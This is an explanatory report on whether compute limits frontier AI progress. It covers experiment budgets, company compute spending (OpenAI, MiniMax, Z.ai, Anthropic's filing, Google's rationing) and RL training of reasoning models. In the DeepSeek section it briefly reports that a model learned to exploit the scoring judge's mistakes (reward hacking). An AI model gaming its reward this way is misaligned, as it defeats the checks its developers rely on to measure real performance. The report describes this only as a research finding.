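# Is compute the main bottleneck for frontier AI progress? How the number and size of experiments affect which methods succeed

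## The claim, and what would count as evidence for it

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI models. They count it in arithmetic operations, in hours of chip time or in money. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. For a language model, the kind of AI model that produces text, a simple rule gives the figure closely enough:

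C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. One H100, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so it would need about 33 hours at full speed, and longer in practice. According to figures in Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), that year's frontier (most capable) models took between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

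Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, the first and usually the longest stage, the model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data, and the result is a base model. Post-training is everything after that, including fine-tuning, which continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries outputs and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that earn a reward. The final training run is the one that produces the released model. Developers run experiments before it, including trial runs on small models, comparisons of methods, and whole models that are never released. According to published estimates, OpenAI's experiments use more compute than its final training runs.

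*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that people who discuss compute usually mean only the compute used in the training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five possible bottlenecks: human labour, compute for experiments, compute for running AI systems that do research, data, and compute for training. The main bottleneck is the input for which a small increase, with the others held fixed, would speed up progress most. A developer that cannot do without researchers may therefore still gain more from another thousand chips than from another ten people.

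### Three claims

It is hard to tell whether a new training method works from its description alone, so researchers have to train a model with it to find out. This report tests the view that ideas for methods are plentiful but trying them takes a lot of compute, so compute sets the pace of progress. This view contains three separate claims, and some could be true even if others are false.

The budget claim is that compute limits how many experiments a developer can run and how large each can be. Hardly anyone disputes this. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) states that with more compute, researchers can run more experiments to validate their ideas.

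The selection claim is that these limits decide which methods researchers find to work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives two reasons to believe it. First, many changes that look good in small models fail in large ones, according to Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Second, training a model to reason would plausibly have been wasted effort on a model the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The selection claim would be false if small tests ranked methods in the same order as large ones, because a poor lab would then find the same winning methods for less money. The budget claim would still be true in that case.

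The waiting claim is that many successful methods are old, published ideas that needed scale to succeed. But they could also have needed a dataset, working software, or somebody patient enough to get the details right. A long gap between publication and success is therefore compatible with nearly every account of AI progress.

### More experiments, larger experiments, larger models

Extra compute can help research in different ways. A developer can run more trials in parallel, finish one large trial much sooner, or work with models large enough for a method to help at all.

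In an email to Greg Brockman and Elon Musk on 12 June 2017, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever distinguished the number of experiments from their size and speed. OpenAI (2024) published the email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a selection of correspondence released during its legal dispute with Musk. "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly," Sutskever wrote. He thought running many experiments was much less useful. Until recently, he explained, a large cluster of chips could run more experiments but could not speed up any single one, so a university laboratory could compete with Google, whose only advantage was the number of experiments it could run. Then engineers learned to combine hundreds of chips on one run. An experiment 100 times bigger now took about as long as the old kind, and the smallest competitive cluster became 10 to 100 times larger.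 He expected OpenAI's work on the video game Dota 2 to involve fewer experiments from then on, each at least ten times larger.

This counts against a pure throughput account, on which the richer developer wins because it can run more experiments. It is unclear how strongly, because the 95% is an impression rather than a measurement, and Sutskever was arguing for a purchase: in the same email he asked for ten times as many GPUs (the chips used for training) within two months. He gave a further reason for speed in an email of 12 July 2017, where he wrote that breakthroughs had come from models that take 7 to 10 days to train, because researchers lose track of anything slower and use a bigger model when a run is shorter. In that email he also described OpenAI as "bottlenecked by number of smart people trying out ideas", so it is hard to cite him in support of the view that compute is the only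 bottleneck.

Model size can affect which methods researchers find even when they have enough trials and time. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains this using the compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute an old method needs to reach some level of performance divided by the compute a new method needs to reach the same level. For some methods this ratio is constant, so a test at any size would reveal it, and larger experiments don't make the method easier to find. For a scale-dependent method, the ratio changes with training compute. In Forethought's hypothetical case, it is 2 at 10^15 FLOP and 1,000 at 10^25. Researchers might miss the twofold gain if they had tuned the old method carefully, but they would notice the thousandfold gain even with a clumsy implementation of the new one, so they need less skill to notice the method as runs grow.

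A method can depend on large-scale compute even when the laboratory that discovers it has little. Some methods need a large experiment, while others need only a good base model, and the experiment itself may then need little compute. RL is probably of the second kind. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that it began to work once language models were good enough to earn some reward before any RL training. If one company has paid for the base model and released it, a laboratory with a small budget can run the decisive experiment.

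### A worked example

Suppose that each idea has a 2% chance of working, independently of the others, and that testing one takes 10 units of compute. A developer with 100 units can run 10 tests. The chance that all 10 fail is 0.98^10, or about 82%, which leaves an 18% chance of at least one success. The table adds a developer with more compute, and a harder problem in which a test is informative only if it uses 50 units.

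| Budget | Informative test costs 10 units | Informative test costs 50 units |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 10 tests, 18% chance of a success | 2 tests, 4% |
| 1,000 units | 100 tests, 87% | 20 tests, 33% |

The two developers are equally clever, but someone who saw only their successes might well conclude that the one with more compute had better ideas. When an informative test needs more compute, both are less likely to succeed, but the developer with less compute is hurt more. The ratio between their chances rises from under five to over eight. In the right-hand column, a developer with 40 units has no chance at all, however many small trials it runs.

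By the same arithmetic, compute is not the constraint when a developer has too few ideas worth testing. If the rich developer has only ten, its chance of success at 10 units a test drops from 87% to 18%, and more compute would not help. Better judgement can also have the same effect as more compute. A team that picks its ideas well enough to double the hit rate to 4% has a 34% chance of success on a budget of 100 units, about what it would get by doubling the budget instead.

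The 2% is invented, but it is close to a real figure. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, another of OpenAI's founding researchers, left an AI agent to improve the training of a small language model for two days. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, a success rate of just under 3%. The same 20 changes sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Each success was a small saving of time, not a new method, and both models were small. Still, for changes of this kind, tests on the smaller model were informative about the larger one, as in the left-hand column.

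### Where the account comes from

The best-known statement of the general view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that over 70 years, general methods able to use more computation had beaten methods that relied on human knowledge of the problem. He wrote that computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers plan as if the amount available were constant. His examples include chess, where massive search on special hardware beat the world champion in 1997, Go some twenty years later, speech recognition, and vision. The essay supports the waiting claim but provides little evidence about the selection claim, because Sutton discusses which kind of method wins as computation grows and not how many experiments a laboratory can run.

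Karpathy recalled in 2024 that in about 2011 progress had seemed limited by algorithms, and he was not sure what he would have done with a computer ten times bigger. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper followed in 2020, describing a language model that got better at a wide range of tasks mainly by being larger. Karpathy wrote that he would now know exactly what to do with the bigger computer and would then ask for more, though he allowed that this might not last.

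Sutskever changed his emphasis more than once. In February 2016 he told Musk that the field lacked key ideas and that massive clusters played a less important role. The 95% email followed sixteen months later, and in 2025 he argued that ideas had become scarce again. He could have been right each time, because as one input grows, another becomes the constraint. Evidence about 2017 therefore does not settle whether compute is the main bottleneck in 2026.

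Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has been more consistent. In February 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he still held the "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis he had written down in 2017, according to which clever techniques matter little. Yet raw compute is only one of the seven factors he lists, and much of the list consists of factors from the rival accounts. Two are the quantity and quality of data, and two concern keeping training numerically stable.

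### The rivals, and what each would lead one to expect

If new ideas are the scarce input, then a method should work soon after someone thinks of it, on the hardware available at the time. The version that finally succeeds should contain something earlier versions lacked, and that addition should help in small models too. Barnett provides the most direct evidence for this view. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. Half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with no more than eight H100s. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, a third of the compute used in the one-billion-parameter run described above.

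That counts against the selection claim, at least in pre-training, but less than it seems to, because Barnett could count only published experiments. His count leaves out failed trials and most of the later, larger runs in which other teams checked that an innovation still worked at scale. He also had no access to the closed laboratories. The compute used for each innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, so a compute cap that would have been harmless in 2018 might not be in 2028.

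Supporters of the data account accept that the ideas were old but deny that a lack of compute held them back. In 2016, Alexander Wissner-Gross reviewed six celebrated advances in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*. On average, each came about eighteen years after its key algorithm and less than three years after its key dataset. Jack Morris made a similar argument in 2025 in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*. He wrote that each major advance began when researchers opened a new source of data. Image recognition began with labelled photographs, language models with the web, chatbots with human ratings, and reasoning models with automatic checkers such as compilers. Six chosen cases are a small sample, and the dates can be interpreted in more than one way. Wissner-Gross credits the 1997 chess victory to a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games, while Sutton credits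 search and hardware. Compilers existed for decades before any language model learned from them, so their availability cannot explain why reasoning models arrived in 2024.

Experiments are better evidence than dates. Millidge proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data with compute held fixed, and *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Patel's site, reports a similar test. It paired each of seven model recipes with each of seven text collections from 2019 to 2025, in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The runs were tiny by current standards, and the paper suggests that careful data selection may matter less in bigger models. A more basic problem is that researchers find out which data are better largely by comparing models trained on them,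 so progress in data may itself depend on compute for experiments. Data is a rival explanation to compute only if new datasets help without a compute-intensive search for them.

The same authors make the case for engineering. They argue that much work on model design did little for efficiency at a given size, but made larger amounts of compute usable by keeping training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. If engineering is the constraint, two teams with the same published method and the same chips should get different results. A long wait for progress should end when someone finds an engineering fix, and once the fix is public, other teams should catch up without buying more hardware.

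The remaining candidate for the main bottleneck is research labour. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) called human time a "massive binding constraint" that automation would remove. Two others said the hard part is validation, because ideas are easy to generate but bad ones are hard to weed out. If labour is the bottleneck, adding people or AI agents without adding compute should speed up discovery. Whether it does depends partly on how large the experiments need to be. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), labour can readily replace compute under one set of assumptions, but hardly at all if progress depends on experiments at frontier scale.

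If compute is the constraint, an old method should begin to work at a larger scale with little modification, and laboratories without that scale should discover this late or not at all. Chronology alone is weak evidence for this, because the compute available to leading developers has grown so steadily that any delayed success comes after an increase in compute. Datasets and research teams were also growing over the same years. Much stronger evidence comes from training with the same method at several sizes while changing nothing else, or from rerunning a modern recipe at the old scale to see whether it would have worked all along. Failures matter as much, though companies seldom publish them, because a method that still fails in a large trial is evidence that insufficient scale was not the problem.

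## How AI companies divide their compute between experiments and final training runs

Outsiders can roughly estimate what AI companies spend on experiments. The best-known estimate, by Epoch AI, is for OpenAI in 2024. It uses press reports about documents that OpenAI shared with investors that September, which listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users) and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over "multiple years", so the $1 billion was only the part it charged to 2024. Epoch AI assumed a period of two years and doubled the figure, which brought the total to about $7 billion, including $5 billion for research and development (R&D). The R&D figure combines training and research because Epoch AI did not know where OpenAI draws the line between them.

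To estimate how much of the $5 billion went to final training runs, Epoch AI added up the cost of those runs for models that OpenAI released or announced between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. This period starts and ends a little later than the spending because a company pays to train a model some months before the public sees it. The most expensive run was probably GPT-4.5, for which Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The other models included GPT-4o, the video generator Sora Turbo and OpenAI's first reasoning models. All the runs together cost about $500 million, a tenth of the spending on R&D compute.

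Final training runs would account for a minority of the R&D total even if these assumptions were far off. At the top of all three ranges, GPT-4.5 would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the total. If OpenAI spread its research cost over three years instead of two, the total rises to $6 billion and the share of the final runs drops to about 8%. A bigger problem is that the documents date from September, so the figures for the last quarter are projections. Epoch AI warns against relying on them completely, though it found the total consistent with OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion and its widely reported losses.

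The estimate is also for 2024, and OpenAI's spending on compute has grown since then. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and testimony by its president, Greg Brockman, that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. The split may not hold for a budget seven times as large as in 2024.

### Two smaller companies

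In January 2026 two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and disclosed how much they had spent on R&D compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared those sums with the estimated cost of the models each company had released.

| Company | Period of spending | Compute for R&D | Final runs of released models | Share |
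|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | about $480 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | about $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | about $27 million | 12.3% |

The companies do not publish the cost of a run, so Denain and Wu calculated it from the FLOP:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

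Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can perform in a second, here 9.89 × 10^14 for the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed a real run achieves, and 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Denain and Wu assumed a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training and ordinary fine-tuning, and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP at 25% and $2 takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million. The cost falls to $12 million with the highest utilisation and lowest price, and rises to $56 million with the lowest utilisation and highest price. They carried this uncertainty through to the shares in the table by repeating the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values. Each time they used one price and one set of utilisation rates for all the models, because they thought these depend mostly on the market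 and the period. This is the cautious choice, because errors then cannot cancel out between models.

The chip time used for reinforcement learning (RL) is harder to estimate because the model spends much of the run producing outputs, which uses the chips less efficiently than training on those outputs does. The article's main text gives a utilisation of 5% to 20% for RL, but its appendix gives 1% to 10%. Halving the utilisation doubles the chip time needed, so if the lower range is correct, final runs would take up a noticeably larger share of compute at any company that used a lot of RL.

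MiniMax's 22.6% depends heavily on the cost of one model, the video generator Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate was probably between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share is 12.2%, close to Z.ai's, but that is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's share is probably too high because the company disclosed what it paid outside compute suppliers but not the cost of its own hardware, so its real R&D total is larger.

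These are all shares of spending, not operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs crash, researchers stop to debug, and machines wait between runs. Suppose final runs take 10% of the spending and use chips twice as efficiently as everything else. They then account for 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%, of the operations. The gap in efficiency would have to be much larger for final runs to account for most of the operations at OpenAI or Z.ai.

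Denain and Wu also compared the companies to test whether experiments are mostly a search for what works. If they are, a company behind the frontier should be able to learn the answers from the leaders, skip much of the search and put a larger share of its compute into final runs. MiniMax, which Anthropic accuses of collecting its models' outputs on a large scale, does have the highest share. Z.ai is also behind the frontier, but its share is close to OpenAI's. With only three companies and such wide ranges, the evidence is inconclusive, as Denain and Wu say.

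### What a large share implies

It is tempting to conclude from OpenAI's 90% that experiments are the bottleneck. Part of the inference is sound. Managers who could have paid for a much larger final run chose to pay for other R&D, so they presumably thought it was worth more. But the share does not reveal how much the next experiment would add. Suppose that progress depends on compute for experiments, E, and compute for final runs, F, in this way:

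Progress = E^a × F^b

If progress is proportional to EᵃFᵇ, where E is compute spending on experiments and F is compute spending on final training runs, a company that wants the most progress from a fixed budget will spend the fraction a ÷ (a + b) on experiments. That fraction is 90% both when a is 0.9 and b is 0.1 and when a is 0.09 and b is 0.01. Doubling the compute budget doubles progress in the first case but adds only about 7% in the second, and an outsider who sees only the split cannot tell which case applies. In both cases, an extra dollar adds as much progress in a final run as in an experiment, because otherwise the company would have moved the money.

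The formula does not include researchers, so a company with spare chips and a severe shortage of good researchers could divide its compute in exactly the same way. The split therefore reflects the trade-off between experiments and final training runs, and provides hardly any evidence about whether compute or labour limits progress more.

Not all of the compute used outside the final runs goes to testing ideas. Epoch AI's remainder for OpenAI includes scaling experiments, basic research, models that OpenAI never released and the production of synthetic data, which is training data that a model writes or rewrites. Generating a few trillion tokens of synthetic text for a model that the company has already decided to train is more like buying raw material than doing research. Nobody outside the company knows how the $4.5 billion divides among these uses, so 90% is an upper limit on the share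 that paid for experiments. Some of that money also paid for crashed jobs and idle chips. Better engineering could reduce this waste and allow more experiments on the same chips, as one would expect from the engineering account of progress.

### Anthropic's prospectus

More recent figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus the company filed on 26 October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports two figures from the filing and estimates two more.

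| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Filing |
| Cost of revenue (serving paying customers) | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Filing |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | Estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | Estimate |

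The last row is the first row minus the second and third. It comes to about two-thirds of Anthropic's compute in 2026, up from about half in 2025. Cost of revenue may include some expenses other than compute, in which case serving customers took less of the total and the remainder is larger. Anthropic does not disclose how it splits its compute between training, research and serving, so the common claim that most of it goes to R&D is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

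The remainder also includes Anthropic's own use of Claude. When an employee has Claude write code for the billing system, that compute appears in the same row as an experiment on a new training method. The filing also has no figure for final training runs to compare with OpenAI's 9.6%.

The filing also gives an idea of how much revenue Anthropic gave up by keeping compute for R&D. Its revenue in those six months was $16.3 billion, nearly $7 for every dollar it spent on serving customers, and it had more demand than it could meet. If it could have sold some of its research compute at close to that rate, it gave up several dollars of revenue for each dollar's worth it kept. The $7 is an average, and additional customers might have brought in much less. Even so, this is better evidence that Anthropic's managers value R&D compute highly than R&D's share of compute alone. But they may value it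 for commercial reasons, since a company that expects customers to leave for whichever model is best will pay a lot for experiments that yield small improvements.

The filing also describes a shortage of chips for customers: Anthropic has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". This is not direct evidence that compute limits research, because a company can have too few chips for its customers and still have more than its researchers can put to good use. Customer demand can still affect research, because Anthropic runs its chips as a single pool and, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), assigns them to wherever they are most productive. More customers therefore increase the sales Anthropic gives up to run each experiment. That could slow research, but it does not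 show that research was already short of compute.

The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reported from the amended filing that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half. It had secured $5 billion of capacity on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it pays under its multi-year agreements. In principle it could have taken that capacity from research instead, and it may have taken some, but it was evidently willing to pay a premium to avoid taking all of it.

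Rising prices also make spending a poor measure of how many experiments a company can run. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's spending is growing about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023. But the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60% over the past year, according to a figure from the research firm SemiAnalysis cited in *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. At that price, a dollar buys about 37% less chip time than a year earlier. Anthropic's long contracts shield it from part of the increase.

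Even a very rich company cannot simply buy the compute it wants within a few months, because data centres take years to build. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and its executives spent the spring asking rivals for more. They leased a large amount from Elon Musk's SpaceX, while Meta considered a similar request and turned it down. Money was not the constraint, since Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of September, according to CNN Chile.

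### Rationing at Google

Google has more AI compute than any other company. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned about a quarter of the world's total, equivalent to about five million H100s, while OpenAI rented the equivalent of 1.7 million. But about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and recommendation systems and other internal products use part of the rest. Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, uses slightly under half, including the compute for running its models for users. It is therefore unclear whether DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI.

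Its researchers compete for that share. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*, a Bloomberg report from May 2026, describes how this affected Andrew Dai, who worked in the laboratory. In the summer of 2025, Dai photographed a board game he was playing and asked Gemini, Google's main AI model, who was winning. Neither Gemini nor its rivals could answer correctly. Dai wanted to build a model that understood images better, but after talking to colleagues he concluded that he would never get enough compute for it at Google. He left and founded a company, Elorian, to build it.

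Dai also recalled that a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and that some people gave up their work as a result. This is a direct example of a final run taking compute from experiments, though no one knows what the paused projects would have found.

Senior researchers are not guaranteed compute either. In 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, and had him work on Gemini and other projects. Less than two years later, according to the Hindustan Times, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards. The timing suggests a connection, but the report does not establish that he left because of the cut, or that the other project was a worse use of the chips. It also describes Google co-founder Sergey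 Brin overriding the formal process to move compute to projects he considers important. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind until August 2026, was reportedly frustrated that long-term research got so little compute.

Google says it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for balancing the needs of customers against long-term research. That may well be true. Any organisation without enough chips for every proposal has to refuse some, and most of the people who described the shortage to Bloomberg had left Google, several to start their own companies.

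Still, these accounts support the budget claim, that compute limits which experiments researchers can run. They are less clear about whether Google as a whole has too little compute. Anna Goldie, who left DeepMind to co-found Ricursive Intelligence, said that Google had offered her more compute to stay. Her start-up, which has raised $335 million, obtained about as much from outside suppliers. Google's total is vastly larger than that, so she had been limited there by her share of it and the layers of permission above her. Doubling Google's compute would not have helped her much if the increase had gone to Gemini and the cloud customers.

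Rationing compute can also affect which methods succeed, because an idea may get no test if managers do not expect it to be useful. Google Brain, which became part of Google DeepMind in 2023, gave each researcher credits to spend on chips in an internal market, and some borrowed credits from colleagues who were asleep or on holiday. Google still keeps a pool of compute for individual researchers, but it shrinks when a large model is in training. Dai said that people who want more than their share of the pool now tend to choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini.

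Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo and later on Gemini, thought Google was giving too little compute to post-training. He and a colleague, Misha Laskin, believed reinforcement learning was the next frontier but were not sure Google would pursue it. They left in 2024 to found their own company. That September, OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason.

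## Reinforcement learning on reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is the working that a language model writes before its answer, such as the lines of a calculation. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning (RL) on the model's own traces, and other leading developers soon did the same. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had described a simple version of this idea two and a half years before o1. The delay fits the waiting claim, that many successful methods are old ideas that needed scale, though much besides scale changed in the meantime.

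STaR starts with a few worked examples and a set of questions with known answers. The model writes a trace and an answer for each question. The researchers keep the traces that led to right answers, fine-tune the original model on them, and use the improved model to write a new set. When the model gets a question wrong, they show it the answer and ask for a trace that leads there. The core idea comes from expert iteration, an RL technique from 2017.

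Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a freely available model with six billion parameters. Its score on a test of common-sense questions rose from 37% to 72.5%, almost matching a fine-tuned GPT-3 about thirty times larger. Its score on grade-school maths problems rose only from 3% to 11%. The method failed with GPT-2 even on addition, because it needs a model that already does better than chance. Zelikman and colleagues expected a stronger model to gain more.

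Limited compute also kept the STaR researchers from searching thoroughly for good training settings and led them to cap the length of training on the maths problems. When they had the model write more varied traces, the results got worse because more traces reached the right answer through bad reasoning. Later methods depend on varied traces, so this small experiment seems to have been misleading, as the selection claim would predict. The comparison is imperfect, though, because STaR trained only on traces with right answers, while later methods also use those with wrong answers.

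### Checking the steps or only the answer

Researchers then put a lot of work into judging traces. A verifier is a model that estimates whether another model's solution is right. Training it on final answers takes little labour, but solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps then count as good. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared this with feedback on every step. With step-by-step feedback, the verifier was better at picking the best of 500 solutions to each maths problem, however much training data it had. The improvement was about 8%, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), but the feedback took a lot of labour because people had to check every step by hand.

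A later method, Math-Shepherd, replaced that labour with compute. As *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains, a model continues a solution several times from a given step, and the step's score is the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer.

OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1. Its September 2024 announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, reported only that o1 improved steadily with more RL and with more time to think before answering. Most of the public evidence comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released R1, a reasoning model of similar ability, in January 2025 and described its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

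DeepSeek tried rewarding individual reasoning steps but gave up. Steps were hard to define and hard to check, and the model learned to exploit the mistakes of the judge model that scored them (reward hacking). Retraining the judge took extra compute. DeepSeek also tried a tree search like AlphaGo's, but text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves. Checking the final answer with a fixed rule was simpler and worked. DeepSeek had several plausible ideas and needed compute-intensive trials to choose among them. It cautions that its failures do not prove the other methods hopeless, and step rewards are still in use. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes one system, PRIME, that infers step rewards from final answers, without separate step labels.

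### The training loop

DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm its researchers had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The simplest example is R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained from its base model with RL alone. At each training step, the model received 32 problems and wrote 16 traces for each, choosing its words partly at random so that the traces differed. A program then compared each maths answer with the known one, or ran the code against tests. A right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with a further reward for using the required format.

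The next step is to compare the traces for the same problem. The advantage of trace i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of all r in the group) ÷ standard deviation of all r in the group

where r_i is its reward. Ignoring the format reward, suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right trace has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87, and the others have −0.26 each. A rare success therefore counts for more.

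Finally, the training procedure changes the model's parameters to increase

J = average over the group of min(ρ_i × A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i) − β × D

Here ρ_i is the probability of trace i under the current model, divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Raising J makes traces with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. The clip function limits ρ_i to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which stops one batch from changing the model too much. D is a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a reference copy, and DeepSeek set its weight, β, to 0.001.

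R1-Zero trained for 10,400 such steps and generated about 5.3 million traces. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO, 2017), trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and compute. DeepSeek compared the two on a set of maths problems. PPO did considerably worse with its usual settings but nearly as well after DeepSeek tuned one of them. GRPO made the training less compute-intensive and easier to set up, but the training would probably have been possible without it.

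### Why a weak base model stalls

If all 16 traces fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem. The same happens if all 16 succeed. When each trace has a chance p of being right, the chance that a group contains both right and wrong traces is

1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16

| Chance that a trace is right | Chance that the group is useful | Traces written per useful group |
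|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | about 1,000 |
| 1% | 15% | about 108 |
| 10% | 81% | about 20 |
| 50% | almost 100% | 16 |
| 99% | 15% | about 108 |

A base model that succeeds 10% of the time needs about a fiftieth as many traces to get a useful group as a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time. A rich developer could make up for a weak base model by sampling more. Raising the weaker model's chance of at least one success from 1.6% to 81% would take about 1,700 traces per problem instead of 16, and nearly all of that compute would go into wrong answers.

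Adding easier problems is a remedy that takes less compute. When Zelikman and colleagues trained GPT-J on addition without showing it answers, it learned sums of a given length only after it had mastered shorter ones. A weak model can therefore make progress if the dataset includes problems it sometimes solves. This supports the view that data is the bottleneck, because somebody has to find or write those problems. Easier problems were not enough for GPT-2, which failed on addition too.

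### DeepSeek's tests on smaller models

DeepSeek first tried RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both began to repeat themselves as their traces grew longer. DeepSeek then moved to models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters, which all improved substantially. It recommends that anyone testing RL from scratch use a sufficiently large model. A laboratory that had enough compute only for the 7-billion-parameter test might well have dropped the method, so this is fairly direct evidence for the selection claim.

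Yet DeepSeek also got RL to work on another model of the same size, Qwen2-Math-7B. DeepSeek chose this model because it was released in August 2024, before o1, and so could not have learned from the outputs of reasoning models. After about 10,000 steps, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for its ordinary chat version and 9.3% for GPT-4o. Parameter count therefore cannot fully explain whether RL works. Qwen2-Math is a specialised maths model, and its training had probably given it a higher success rate before RL began. If so, better data made RL work here, as extra size did in DeepSeek's other runs.

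DeepSeek also tested whether a medium-sized model could learn to reason as well through its own RL as by imitating R1. It trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter base model, with more than 10,000 steps of RL. It trained another copy by distillation, fine-tuning it on R1's outputs.

| 32-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B after RL | 47.0% | 40.2% |
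| QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier reasoning model | 50.0% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B after distillation from R1 | 72.6% | 57.2% |

The distilled copy reasons much better than the same-sized model trained directly with RL. RL from that starting point did not produce the better traces, but the model could imitate them once a larger model had produced them. Scale seems to matter more for discovering good reasoning than for using it. However, the comparison does not hold total compute constant, since distillation benefits from all the compute DeepSeek had already used for R1. A better RL recipe might also have narrowed the gap.

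### Recipes that keep improving

DeepSeek's tests varied the size of the model. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) kept the model mostly the same and varied the recipe and amount of RL. They used more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. In most runs, they took an 8-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on reasoning traces and trained it to solve maths problems. They tested the model every 100 steps on 1,000 problems they had set aside.

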